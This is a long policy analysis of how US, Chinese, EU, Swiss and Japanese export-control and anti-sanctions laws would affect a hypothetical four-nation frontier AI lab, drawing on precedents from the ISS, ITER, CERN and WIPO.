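Compliance with US law will probably fail as a defence in China. The closest precedent is a shipping case that the Supreme People's Court published in June 2026. A Singaporean carrier had refused to deliver goods worth 4.99 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese company that sent them. According to CMS, the Shanghai Maritime Court held that the carrier had violated the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and had to compensate the Hong Kong company that sued, even though Singaporean law governed the contract. Choosing Swiss law for the server contract would therefore offer little protection in a Chinese court.

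The supplier could still argue that the Shanghai case concerned sanctions, while an export control is an ordinary security rule and not a discriminatory restriction. That argument is hard to maintain when the US government has blacklisted the institute by name. The supplier might do better if it refused under a rule that applied to every buyer.

It could also argue that the Ministry of Justice had never declared the US rule improper. Squire Patton Boggs describes such a finding as the precondition for every other tool in Decree 835, so this argument should defeat a claim under the decree. It might not defeat one under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, on which the Shanghai court relied.

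If the ministry declared the rule improper, the supplier would find the exemption hard to use, because it is worded for Chinese citizens and organisations. A subsidiary in Shenzhen could apply, but its Californian parent apparently could not.

A contract can reduce the damage by requiring the supplier to support each team only while the supplier holds any licence it needs, so that losing a licence is not a breach. The institute would then have a weak contract claim, but it could still bring a claim directly under the statute.

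Most of the risk falls on the supplier, and its size depends on how much business the supplier has in China. A small Swiss firm with no business there could probably ignore a Chinese judgment unless a court elsewhere enforced it. A large American company could lose factories, customers and access to Chinese data. It might ask the lab to cover its losses. If the lab agreed and its four members shared costs equally, China, the United States, France and Japan would each pay $2 million of an $8 million award to the Beijing institute.

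The lab could itself become a defendant if its administrators closed the team's accounts to satisfy the supplier. It should at least not ask a Chinese employee to close them, since Beijing could punish that employee most easily. The lab would also be at risk if China blacklisted a supplier that is one of the lab's partners, because Decree 835 extends penalties to organisations that a blacklisted company helps to establish or run.

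The Chinese government is in the best position to remove this conflict. It could promise in the founding agreement not to act against suppliers that follow listed US rules, and require every Chinese participant to waive related claims. Decree 835 expressly allows governments to settle overlapping claims of jurisdiction by treaty or consultation. A Chinese court might not honour an institute's waiver of rights under a mandatory law, so suppliers would probably also want the promise in Chinese legislation.

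### France, Switzerland and Japan

The other members create fewer problems. France applies the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which has a common control list but leaves most licensing decisions to national authorities. Shipping a listed item from Paris to Zurich is an export because Switzerland is outside the EU. A standing EU authorisation covers most listed items for Switzerland, Japan and the United States, but not for China. The regulation has no general deemed-export rule, so a French engineer can usually explain listed technology to a Chinese colleague in Paris, though she may need a licence to email it to Beijing.

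The EU has its own blocking statute, from 1996, but it covers only the US laws it lists, mainly sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A French supplier can therefore obey the US chip rules without breaching it.

As host, Switzerland would license exports from the lab under its Goods Control Act. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. A US BIS officer who inspected the chips in Zurich without that permission could commit an offence, and so could a lab manager who helped. The members should settle this in their agreement with the Swiss government, for example by allowing joint inspections with Swiss officials present.

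Japan follows the United States most closely on chip-making equipment. It began controlling exports of 23 types in 2023, and the Shenzhen bulletin reports that Japan added advanced packaging equipment on 1 August 2026. The bulletin also repeats a trade newsletter's estimate, which deserves caution, that Japan refuses 70 to 80 per cent of export licence applications for China. Neither Japan nor the EU has copied the American headquarters test or the limit on remote computing, but the US rules still largely bind the lab.

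China's restrictions on Japan may cause the lab more trouble than Japan's own controls. In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use items to military users in Japan or for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. Zhong Lun explains that the ban also covers transfers of Chinese-origin items to Japanese people and organisations through other countries. In February China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export-control list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. A Chinese engineer in Zurich might therefore have to consider whether sharing a Chinese dual-use program with a Japanese colleague would strengthen Japan's military, even if the United States left the lab.

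## What happened on the International Space Station

The United States has shared a large technical project with a rival before. American and Russian crews have lived on the International Space Station since November 2000, and their governments run it together with Japan, Canada and 11 European countries. Before they could build it, the partners had to settle which data and hardware they would give one another, which they did in an intergovernmental agreement in January 1998. The agreement names the United States, France, Japan and Switzerland, four of the five countries whose laws affect the example lab. China, the fifth, is not named, and Congress separately restricts NASA's work with it.

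### What the partners promised to share

Article 19 of the agreement requires each partner, acting through its space agency, to transfer the technical data and goods necessary for its share of the work. The full text is in the schedule to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999).

The space station agreement requires partners to transfer the goods and data needed for their work, but with two conditions. Both sides must consider the transfer necessary, so a reluctant agency can reply that its partner could manage without the item. The agreement also does not oblige any state to transfer anything "in contravention of its national laws or regulations", so export controls still apply. If the lab's founding agreement copied this clause, the United States could refuse to license chips for Zurich without breaching it.

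The duty helps when the law lets a government choose whether to share, as US law now does with most secret training methods. Under a clause like Article 19, the United States could not withhold such a method just because it preferred not to share it, and would at least have to argue that the lab did not need it. Governments must also deal quickly with requests from one another's agencies.

The agreement gives transfers between companies weaker support. Governments promise their best efforts to handle requests for permission quickly and are supposed to encourage such exchanges, but national law governs the transfers. Exchanges between companies did develop, as expected in the agreement, and most of the later trouble was about them.

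Article 19 sets up a marking system for the controlled items that partners do transfer. The agency that sends a controlled drawing or part attaches a notice with conditions, for example that the recipient may use it only for the station and may not pass it to outsiders without written permission. The receiving government must ensure that everyone, including subcontractors, follows the notice. A country that leaves the partnership remains bound by the notices on what it has already received, unless the partners agree otherwise. Partners transfer classified items only if both sides consent.

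The partners normally exchange interface, integration and safety data without these restrictions. A Japanese engineer who designs a module must know the size of the hatch it will connect to and the voltage of the power supply, and flight controllers must know what happens if a battery overheats. They do not ordinarily need the manufacturing drawings. If detailed design or manufacturing data are necessary for one of these purposes, the general duty applies, with its exception for national law, and the sender may mark the data.

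The governments promised more on some other subjects. One paragraph of Article 18 requires them to let necessary goods and software in and out free of customs duty, whatever their country of origin, and makes no exception for national law. The lab's members should want a similar clause, because chips for a Chinese site might face a US tariff.

Article 21 even limits national secrecy laws. If a French astronaut invents something on the station, the United States may not use its rules on secret inventions to stop her from applying for a patent in another partner state, provided that state can keep sensitive applications secret. Congress had to change American law to allow this. The partners could therefore override a national security rule, but they chose not to do so for export controls.

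### The agreement's standing in US law

Gantt (2002) explains in *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* that the agreement is a treaty under international law but not under the US Constitution. The President made it as an executive agreement, using authority Congress had already given in the 1958 act that created NASA and in a later NASA authorisation act, and never submitted it to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. When the partners made the first version in 1988, without Russia, there was some doubt whether the Senate would reach that majority in time.

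The agreement still binds the United States internationally. Gantt, a Washington lawyer, did not know whether the executive branch had ever decided that the agreement's provisions were self-executing, meaning that US courts and agencies could apply them without a further act of Congress. The answer hardly matters for export controls, because a judge who applied Article 19 directly would also have to apply its exception for national law.

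### NASA's licences in the 1990s

NASA had to apply for licences much like any other exporter. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists nine individual licences that the Commerce Department had issued for the station since April 1995. One comprehensive licence also let NASA export a list of pre-approved items without asking each time.

The comprehensive licence was meant to replace individual licences, but NASA used it only once. The licence's list had gone out of date, and NASA found it easier to apply for a new individual licence than to amend the list. A blanket licence for the lab would have the same problem, because its list would go out of date with every new generation of chips.

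The State Department had not issued NASA any licence for the station by then, though NASA had needed at least one. In 1997 NASA authorised a shipment of radiation-hardened electronic parts to Russia without the required State Department approval. GAO also found that staff needed more training in the export rules and managers needed to be more involved. In its internal audits of 1997 and 1998, NASA did little more than complete a checklist.

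The partners also did not all receive the same technology. NASA expected to export encryption technology to protect commands sent from the ground to the station, but only to its European and Japanese partners. Russia would not have received it, even though it was a full partner. China might similarly own a quarter of the lab without getting a proportional share of the access.

### The dispute over technical assistance agreements

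André Farand, an export-control specialist at the European Space Agency (ESA), told SpaceNews in 2007 that the agency had no trouble with the ITAR for 15 years, because civil servants at the space agencies exchanged data and goods under what he called the intergovernmental agreement's exemption. Then, in 2004, ESA was asked to sign technical assistance agreements (TAAs), the usual State Department approvals under the ITAR, for its Columbus laboratory module. Requests from other American companies followed.

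European officials argued that the intergovernmental agreement already covered their work with NASA. Their argument was fair for exchanges between the agencies but weak for exchanges with American companies, which Article 19 leaves to national law. Even between the agencies, the article exempts nobody from national law, and the word "exemption" was Farand's. Loose checking may also explain some of the earlier calm, judging by what GAO found at NASA.

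It is unclear why the demands began in 2004. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, said that the partners had won some freedom to exchange data at the start but that the restrictions had gradually returned. Mike Deal, who once handled Boeing's export compliance for the station, recalled in a reader's comment on a blog post, Burns (2007), *NASA Reveals Purported Solution to Its ITAR Problems*, that the State Department had granted NASA an exception in the late 1990s, though he no longer had a copy. He also wrote that the department counted only hardware attached to the station as part of it, not spacecraft that served it. This might explain the trouble over cargo ships, but not over Columbus, which was going to be a permanent part of the station.

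The dispute became urgent because Europe's uncrewed cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, was due to fly for the first time in late 2007. Burns explains that the vehicle was a defence article on the US Munitions List. NASA's contractors would normally have helped solve problems during the flight, but without signed TAAs they could not discuss the vehicle's technical data with the Europeans who had built it.

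In December 2006 NASA's head, Michael Griffin, wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice asking for relief. Two months later a task force that NASA had set up urged State to exempt some contractors quickly so that they could prepare for the flight. On 5 April Griffin still had no reply. According to *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission* (Berger, 2007), Gerstenmaier reported some progress in talks with State in mid-May but did not expect big changes. He pointed to the Defense Department's existing exemptions as a possible model. A few days later Burns wrote that State had not yet acted on the request.

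Rather than wait, NASA trained its own civil servants to do more of the work that contractors would otherwise have done, because it believed existing exemptions let government employees share certain technical data with foreigners. Burns wrote that civil servants had no such exemption. Deal agreed that many officials at NASA and the defence agencies overestimated their freedom to share data. Gerstenmaier told SpaceNews that a team made up only of civil servants would provide less support than NASA wanted.

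The lab could try the same thing by replacing an American contractor's staff with engineers borrowed from the US Energy Department. That might work with French and Japanese colleagues, but it would probably fail with Chinese ones wherever the ITAR applied, because its exemptions generally exclude China.

### Why ESA refused to sign

The US government had no standard form for a technical assistance agreement (TAA). Each company wrote its own, often with the most restrictive wording its lawyers could think of, and Farand complained that ten companies would produce ten different agreements.

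Some companies drafted technical assistance agreements (TAAs) that listed only Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, where ESA's station directorate was based. ESA had 17 member states and its headquarters in Paris, so if it had signed these drafts, its station managers in the Netherlands could not have discussed the American data with their own head office or with a Spanish colleague in the same building. Some of ESA's own contractors had already signed TAAs and then could not talk to ESA. The State and Defense Departments could take months to approve even a new address on a TAA.

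Under the intergovernmental agreement, anything a partner's agency transfers to ESA counts as destined for ESA, all the European partner states and ESA's designated station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise. This solves the problem of listing countries, but only for transfers by agencies, so it did not help with the companies' drafts.

The same solution could backfire at the joint lab. If a clause counted every transfer to the lab as a transfer to all four members, staff could talk freely among themselves once an item had arrived. But US officials would review each American shipment as an export to China as well as to France and Japan. Without the clause, an American supplier might list only France and Japan in its paperwork, and its engineers would then have to leave any meeting that a Chinese colleague joined.

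ESA's other objection was about its legal status. Its officials are international civil servants with immunities like those of United Nations staff, and some of the drafts claimed to override ESA's immunity from certain US laws. ESA feared that signing one would set a precedent. Still, Farand said ESA signed when a TAA was clearly needed to avoid a delay and extra cost.

He knew of no case in which ESA's resistance had substantially held up a major deliverable, though he had an interest in saying so, since ESA was the party refusing to sign. When SpaceNews asked a NASA export specialist for a specific example of harm, he said that unsigned TAAs had the "potential to impact schedule and progress". The two agencies disagreed about who was at fault, but neither could name a serious delay. The cargo ship flew in March 2008 and practised docking with the station in April.

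The space agencies could tolerate delays because building and testing a spacecraft takes years anyway. But the lab might train a frontier model in about two months, so if an amendment to a supplier's licence took three months, the model might be finished before the supplier's engineers could lawfully discuss it.

ESA eventually accepted that it could not avoid TAAs. Farand expected them to play a larger part in future exploration programmes, where companies would do more of the work and the station's intergovernmental agreement would not apply.

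### Russia's place in the partnership

The dispute with ESA was between allies. With Russia, Washington worried mainly that Russian engineers would sell missile technology to countries such as Iran.

The partners invited Russia to join in December 1993. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, list the American motives beyond the station itself. The United States wanted to give Russian engineers civilian work, bring hard currency into the Russian economy, and give Russian companies a reason to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared export limits on missiles and their parts. The two companies with the most to gain from the station also made missile parts.

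The Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) shows that Russia's entry into the space station programme was closely linked to its commitment to limit missile exports. On 2 September 1993, Vice President Al Gore announced both that Russia would join the programme and that it had agreed to respect the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States promised $400 million for the cooperation, and NASA paid Russia about $800 million from 1994 to 1998.

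Participants in a workshop that Logsdon and Millar held for NASA in 2000 credited the cooperation with moving Russian companies towards civilian products and Western customers. But reports of Russian help for Iran's missile programme appeared in 1996 and continued, and in 1999 members of Congress heard allegations that parts of the Russian space agency's own network were involved.

Congress responded by cutting off the money. The U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* (2000) passed both houses unanimously. Its section 6 barred the US government from paying the Russian space agency, bodies under its control or any other part of the Russian government in connection with the station. The President could lift the ban by determining three things:

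- Russia's policy was to oppose the spread of such weapons to Iran.
- Russia was making a sustained effort to prevent transfers of missiles and weapons of mass destruction.
- Neither the Russian space agency nor any body reporting to it had made such a transfer for at least a year.

Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush made that determination. An exception allowed payments to prevent imminent death or grievous injury on board, but it was too narrow to cover ordinary flights.

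The ban became a problem for the United States once Bush decided to retire the space shuttle. After its retirement, only Russia's Soyuz capsule could carry American astronauts, and Russia expected payment. Congress kept the law but repeatedly postponed its effect on the station.

| Congress acted in | NASA could pay until | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | End of 2011 | Russia expected payment for Soyuz as a lifeboat from 2006 |
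| 2008 | 1 July 2016 | NASA needed to order capsules 36 months ahead |
| 2013 | End of 2020 | The shuttle had stopped flying in 2011 |
| 2019 | End of 2025 | New American crew capsules were late |

The last two rows draw on *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* (2019). The 2008 waiver is the most telling because Congress passed it soon after Russian troops fought in Georgia that August. The fighting had put support in Congress in doubt, but the waiver passed by the end of September as part of a large spending bill. According to *Bush Signs NASA Budget, Soyuz Waiver Into Law* (2008), the first waiver had already allowed a deal worth more than $700 million.

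NASA now needs the waiver less, whether or not Congress extended it beyond 2025. American capsules have carried crews since 2020, and since 2022 NASA and the Russian agency Roscosmos have flown each other's crew members without exchanging money. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the two agencies agreed to continue that arrangement and to operate the station through 2030.

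Congress has also protected the work with Russia in advance. When it passed a broad sanctions law against Russia in 2017, it exempted NASA's activities in a section that appears in the U.S. Code as *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. This exemption is far simpler than a waiver that expires every few years.

The 2000 law restricted payments, and the waivers let NASA buy rides but did not permit it to send Russia any technology. None of this shows that Congress would relax export controls for a rival.

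The payment ban suggests that the lab's members would do better to contribute chips, buildings and staff directly, as far as they can, than to pool money. The station's partners mostly pay for their own equipment and send one another little money, so Russia could keep running its modules while NASA was barred from paying it. A lab with a single bank account would be more exposed, because if Congress banned payments to Chinese organisations, the American contribution could not go into an account that also paid a Chinese supplier.

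### What License Exception GOV allows for the station

The EAR now include a standing permission for the station, in paragraph (e) of License Exception GOV. The June 2026 text in the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* limits it to goods under one control-list code, 9A004, that the station needs at short notice, so it mostly covers urgent spare parts.

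"Short notice" means that the exporter must have the item at the launch site, ready for final packing, no more than 45 days after receiving a full description of it and its purpose. If an American supplier receives this description for a replacement valve on 1 March, it can use the exception if the valve reaches the launch site by 15 April. If the spacecraft's hatch closes in June and nobody needs the valve before then, the supplier must find another exception or apply for a licence.

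The exception also allows shipments only to France, Japan, Kazakhstan or Russia, and only if a supply launch is scheduled there. Only people involved in the launch may handle the goods. A foreign manufacturer cannot use the exception to get American components for something it is building. If the launch is delayed, the goods may stay near the site for six months, and the exporter can ask for six more. Russia is still listed as a destination, but separate controls that BIS imposed after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine limit which exceptions exporters may use there.

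The paragraph covers goods but does not mention technology or software. A similar provision for the lab might let a supplier rush a replacement server to Zurich, but it would not let anyone explain a chip design to a Chinese engineer.

Station work can also use the more general part of the exception for US government programmes. According to the eCFR, BIS has decided that NASA's Space Act Agreements, its usual contracts with outside partners, count as such programmes. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that NASA has over 600 of these agreements with foreign entities, and that State proposed an exemption from the arms rules for four space programmes, including the Lunar Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. Deal found the station's rules frustrating but recalled using GOV to send hardware and operating know-how to European contractors, as long as ESA or a government kept an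 office on their premises.

These routes depend on an American agency that runs the programme and is accountable for it. NASA has that role on the station, where the agreement gives the United States the lead in overall management, but a lab with four equal owners has no equivalent agency.

### How far the comparison holds

Export controls were manageable on the station largely because each partner built its own modules and could keep its technology separate. An American can work in the Japanese laboratory for months without seeing how Japan made it. Under Article 21, activity in a module is treated, for intellectual property law, as occurring in the country that registered the module, whatever the nationality of the person involved.

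A trained model cannot be separated this way. If American data, French code and the work of Chinese engineers all go into one training run, the product is a single set of weights, and nobody can remove the American part before sending the rest to Beijing. The marking system would also fail at training, because a notice can stay with a drawing as it moves between offices but is lost once the lab trains a model on the drawing.

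Part of the lab could still work the way the station does. Members could use the model over a network without holding its weights, and the lab could publish the format for requests, much as the station's partners share the dimensions of a docking port. Data centres, testing tools and training datasets could each belong to one member. But the station never had a single object as important as the model's weights. Someone has to store them, and the member who controls that machine holds the most valuable thing the lab has made.

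Safety data would also be harder to share at the lab. The station's safety data is mostly useful for keeping the crew alive, but a full report on one of the lab's safety tests might explain how to break into a certain kind of server. An agreement that let safety data move freely would then give every member a working attack. Even when members share data freely, they may disagree about the risks. NASA and Roscosmos have argued for years about air leaks in a Russian tunnel on the station, and they still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members had to take shelter in a capsule during preparations for repairs.

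The station also uses older technology than the lab would. Its oldest modules have been in orbit since 1998, and much of what it needs today is spare parts and supplies. The lab would be valuable only while its technology was new, which is when governments guard technology most closely.

In 1993 rockets and guidance systems were among the most closely controlled technologies in the world, yet American officials invited companies that made missile parts to join the station partnership. Cooperation was easy despite the risks because Russia already had its own rockets and more experience than the United States of keeping people in orbit for long periods, so Washington did not have to teach it the essentials. China also trains strong AI models of its own, but it would still need the joint laboratory to supply the best chips.

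Russia's weakness in 1993 also helped. Leon Fuerth, one of the American officials behind the invitation, described the arrangement as a partnership of equals, "one of whom was in trouble". The offer was meant to steady a struggling government. Few people in Washington would describe China that way in 2026, so a similar offer to China would be hard to defend on the same grounds.

The partnership has nevertheless lasted through wars, sanctions and a ban on payments. One reason is that the American and Russian segments depend on each other, and at least one person from each country must be on board to operate them. If either country left, it would have great difficulty running its half alone. By contrast, a member of the lab that had received the weights could leave and keep using them.

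## Whether international-organisation status puts the lab outside export law

ESA refused to sign some American companies' agreements partly because the drafts contained terms meant to override its immunity. A joint lab set up by treaty would probably have immunity too, but this almost certainly would not free it entirely from export law. Immunity may keep a government from suing the lab or searching its offices, but it doesn't give the lab a right to buy chips or protect the companies that sell them.

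### What immunity would cover

Governments that create an international organisation usually give it legal personality, so it can sign contracts and own property in its own name. They also give it some immunity from national courts and police.

The founding agreement of ITER (2006) is a useful model because the United States, China and Russia all signed it. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its other members are India, Japan, South Korea and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, through which France takes part. The 2006 agreement also applies to Switzerland, so it covers all five countries whose laws affect the example lab. Article 12 gives the organisation and its staff, in every member's territory, the immunities they need to do their work.

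If the joint lab had the same terms and gave a Chinese institute American source code without the required licence, the US government's ability to take it to court would depend on the lab's immunity. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the President can give an organisation the same immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have, and can protect its property from search. But in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court held that this immunity has the same limits as a foreign government's, which generally doesn't cover commercial activities. Buying servers from a Californian company looks commercial. The members could negotiate stronger protection by treaty, as the United Nations has, so the lab might well be safe from American courts.

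If the lab breached export law, immunity could block prosecution but would not make the breach lawful. Similarly, a diplomat who drives drunk commits an offence even though the local police cannot prosecute him. Governments can grant an organisation immunity and require it to obey the law in the same agreement. Under ITER's agreement, the immunities do not reduce the organisation's duty to obey French law on subjects such as nuclear safety, radiation, the environment and licensing. Export control is not listed separately, and "licensing" may or may not include it, so the article does not settle whether French export law applies to ITER.

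The EAR continue to apply to an item whoever owns it, and they have no general exemption for international organisations. BIS has written special permissions for a few of these organisations, which it would hardly have needed to do if their status already exempted them.

Immunity could even make licences harder to get. Under ITER's agreement, the organisation can waive immunity only if its members agree unanimously. If the lab copied that rule, China could block a waiver for an employee whom the United States accused of diverting technology. Knowing this, American officials might demand a waiver before licensing the technology.

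Everyone the lab deals with would remain bound:

- The Californian supplier needs a licence for a controlled export whether its customer is a shop or a treaty organisation. If prosecutors could not reach the lab, they could still reach the supplier.
- The Taiwanese chip factory would get nothing from the lab's treaty. Taiwan would not be a party to it, and the factory would not be part of the lab.
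- Switzerland would keep its own export law unless it agreed otherwise in a headquarters agreement.
- An American employee who advised a Chinese ministry might claim immunity for official acts. Whether she had it would depend on wording that her own government had helped negotiate, and the lab could waive it.

The US government could punish the lab without going to court by refusing its next licence or putting it on the Entity List, and a frontier lab could not ignore either measure for long.

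### What License Exception GOV gives international bodies

Apart from its paragraph on cooperative programmes run by US agencies, License Exception GOV covers three kinds of international body relevant to the lab. The table uses the June 2026 eCFR text.

| Paragraph | Who benefits | What exporters may send | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, which check that states do not divert nuclear material | Goods and software | Official safeguards use only; the body keeps control of the items and returns them when it no longer needs them |
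| (c) | Cooperating governments, and civil bodies made up entirely of them | Goods, software and technology, with many exclusions | Official use in a cooperating country, in the case of civil agencies |
| (d) | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Goods, software and some technology | Official inspection use; the body keeps effective control; business secrets stay confidential |

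Paragraph (c) looks the most promising for a lab because it is not tied to inspections. It covers cooperating governments, which are those of Country Group A:1 (a list of US partners), Singapore and Taiwan. A note adds civil intergovernmental organisations, but only if every member is a cooperating government. BIS gives ESA as an example. The United Nations, the World Bank and the European aviation safety agency do not qualify, because each has at least one member that is not a cooperating government.

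A lab owned by the United States, France and Japan could probably qualify, but it would lose the benefit if China joined with any share of the votes, even 1 per cent. The members might try making China an observer, since the note is about membership. But then China would have no vote in a lab it was helping to pay for, and the rules on showing controlled technology to Chinese staff would still apply.

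Even the smaller lab would not get everything it wanted under this licence exception. Paragraph (c) excludes certain encryption items, cybersecurity items and the EAR's entire "Very Sensitive List", among other things. A separate section of the EAR restricts all licence exceptions, and a chip seller would have to check it before relying on this one.

The paragraphs on inspectors have no such membership test, so American companies may send controlled equipment to the IAEA and the OPCW without a licence, even though China and Russia belong to both. BIS apparently accepts this because of how the two bodies handle the equipment. Suppose an American company ships a controlled detector to the IAEA in Vienna. Inspectors may take it to any country for safeguards work, provided the agency keeps it under its control or otherwise safeguards it. When the detector becomes obsolete, the agency must return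 it to one of its listed offices, and may then destroy it or dispose of it under the ordinary rules.

The paragraph on chemical weapons goes further, because it covers knowledge as well as equipment. A foreign inspector at an American chemical plant may look at controlled equipment and ask the operators how it works without anyone needing a deemed-export licence. The joint lab would want something similar for its Chinese researchers. However, the permission covers only technology relating to the inspection site and the training of inspectors, so it could not cover a research programme.

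BIS restricts access by nationality even under this exception. Nationals of countries in Country Group E:1, the American list of state supporters of terrorism, need its permission to use certain upgraded computers, whether in person or over a network. The limit applies once exporters have used the exception to send processor assemblies that raise a computer's performance above a set level. Iran is in E:1 and China is not, so an Iranian inspector would need permission to use the computer but a Chinese inspector would not. If BIS ever wrote a paragraph for a joint lab, it could reuse this clause to keep some members' nationals off the fastest computers.

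A lab that trains models for its members to use could not credibly claim to be an inspectorate. An international body that borrowed chips only to test other people's models, and kept the chips under its own control, would have a much better case for being treated like one.

### WIPO's computers for North Korea and Iran

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, came closer than any of the other bodies here to testing whether an international organisation can ignore American export law. For years, its help to national patent offices included computers. Intellectual Property Watch's *Review Of WIPO Shipments To Iran, North Korea Issued* traces the deliveries to Iran and North Korea, both WIPO members, back to at least 2000 and 2001.

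Most of the hardware was ordinary office equipment. The consignment that reached North Korea in early 2012 included a Hewlett-Packard server, a $14,000 printer, a 24-terabyte disk array and a network firewall, according to WTTLonline (2016), reporting on a later congressional hearing. Another UN agency, the UN Development Programme, handled the delivery from China. Moving American goods from China to North Korea is a reexport under the EAR, so US rules still applied.

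WIPO argued that, as an international organisation, it was not bound by US law. After the shipments became public in April 2012, it hired two outside investigators, Stig Edqvist, a Swedish detective, and John Barker, an American lawyer who had worked on export controls at the State Department. They concluded that North Korea and Iran could not lawfully have bought most, if not all, of the American equipment for themselves. The firewall was subject to national security, anti-terrorism and encryption controls.

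The reviewers were more cautious about immunity. Fox News' *U.N. shipment of high tech to North Korea, Iran unjustified and unfathomable* quotes them as saying that only the United States could decide whether UN immunities would exempt WIPO from the *enforcement* of US export laws. The United States would also decide whether those immunities covered the outside contractors who bought and shipped the goods, which the reviewers noted had not always been automatic in the past. The quoted passages do not support WIPO's claim to be outside American law, but they also do not go quite as far as Fox News, which took the report to mean that WIPO had clearly broken that law.

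A second inquiry examined a different question, whether the help violated Security Council resolutions. The UN committee that oversees sanctions on North Korea found that it did not, as WIPO (2012) announced that September, and the committee for Iran sent a similar letter. WIPO could fairly call this a vindication under UN law, but the findings had no bearing on whether an American firewall needed an American licence.

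WIPO had already backed down by then. In July 2012 it stopped sending computers to any country, as Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Announces New Policy On Assistance to North Korea, Iran* (2012) records. It also required its managers to get clearance from its lawyers for any project in a country under UN sanctions. Edqvist and Barker also wanted contractors to obtain any export licences they needed, and WIPO to show "due deference" to members' national laws when it transferred technology.

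Hewlett-Packard also objected, saying the shipments violated its own ban on supplying governments such as North Korea's, according to Fox News' *Experts charge UN high tech shipment to North Korea violates UN sanctions*. A joint lab should worry more than WIPO did about a supplier's objections. WIPO could stop providing computers and still register patents, but a frontier lab could do little without its chip supplier, and it could quickly lose that supplier by claiming immunity from American law.

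The episode also harmed WIPO politically. When a committee of the US House of Representatives called some WIPO employees to testify, the director general, Francis Gurry, refused to let them, saying they had no direct knowledge of the transfers. The US government then demanded written assurances that staff could speak without reprisals. A lab director who used immunity in the same way would antagonise the legislature that approves the American contribution.

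### ITER's promise to respect national controls

As members of ITER, the United States and China have already agreed on how export law should apply to a shared laboratory. Article 20 of the ITER agreement lets members withhold material, equipment or technology if transferring it would break their export-control laws. The space station agreement has a similar clause, but China is not a party to it. ITER members must also use what they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it on for weapons.

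In *Export Control*, Maas (2013), who was ITER's contact person for the subject, read Article 20 as acknowledging that national export laws come first. He also described a working group of the members, the agencies that supply their contributions, and national export-control authorities. The group helps them understand one another's rules but does not interfere with licensing decisions. By 2010 it had reached its fifth meeting, in Tokyo, where it worked on finalising lists of items, according to ITER's *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo* (2010).

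ITER also signs end-user certificates, which are promises to a licensing authority about who will use an item and for what. It had issued 20 by December 2013. ITER would have no reason to sign them if it considered itself exempt from export law. The joint lab should expect to sign them too. It could also copy the working group, so that licensing officers from Washington and Beijing can meet and at least find out early what the other will refuse.

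It is harder to judge how much sensitive technology the members have shared. Like the station's partners, they contribute many components made at home and can keep the manufacturing know-how there. One American contribution is a system that recovers unburnt fuel from the reactor's exhaust. The fuel includes tritium, a form of hydrogen also used in nuclear weapons. Still, a document in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ITER Export Control Awareness Information* (2012) shows that US licensing officers put the technology for developing and using the system in EAR99, a residual class. Exports to China in that class ordinarily need no licence.

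Under Article 10, ITER must also make its results widely available after a reasonable time for securing patents and similar protection. Much of its science can therefore leave the EAR's scope, as published AI papers do. The joint lab would keep many of its results secret, and it would start with chips that are among the most tightly controlled civilian goods in the world. So although ITER is good evidence that the two governments can sign such a clause, it is weak evidence that the clause would cause little trouble at a frontier AI lab.

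### CERN's licences and its break with Russia

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, applies for export licences even though it is an intergovernmental organisation with its own immunities. It sits on the border between Switzerland and France, so for exports from its Swiss site it has the same host country as the example lab.

CERN's *Meyrin_exp_US*, a set of shipping instructions in use in October 2024, covers electronics for its experiments, including custom chips that survive heavy radiation near the particle beam. Governments control such chips because they are also useful in missiles and satellites. To send one abroad from the Swiss site, staff need authorisation from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's export-control authority, and must declare that nobody will use it in a missile. If the item also needs a US Commerce Department licence, they attach that too and may send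 the item only temporarily.

CERN has a standing Swiss licence for dual-use goods going to 29 countries, including the United States and Japan but not China. A physicist could lend a radiation-tolerant chip to a Beijing institute under a second standing licence, as long as she could prove that it came back. To let the institute keep it, CERN would have to ask SECO for a specific licence. Even for goods that need no permit, the person responsible uses a CERN form, *Technical Explanation on the Classification* (2018), to certify to SECO that they have compared the specifications with the Swiss control lists.

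This is how CERN, a large international laboratory on Swiss soil, operates after 70 years, though it is not a court ruling on whether CERN must comply. Switzerland would have little reason to accept less from a new laboratory with far more sensitive hardware.

CERN's break with Russia had little to do with export licences. Russia had observer status and a five-year cooperation agreement but was never a full member, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 CERN's Council suspended the observer status and stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023 the Council decided to end the agreement when it expired on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

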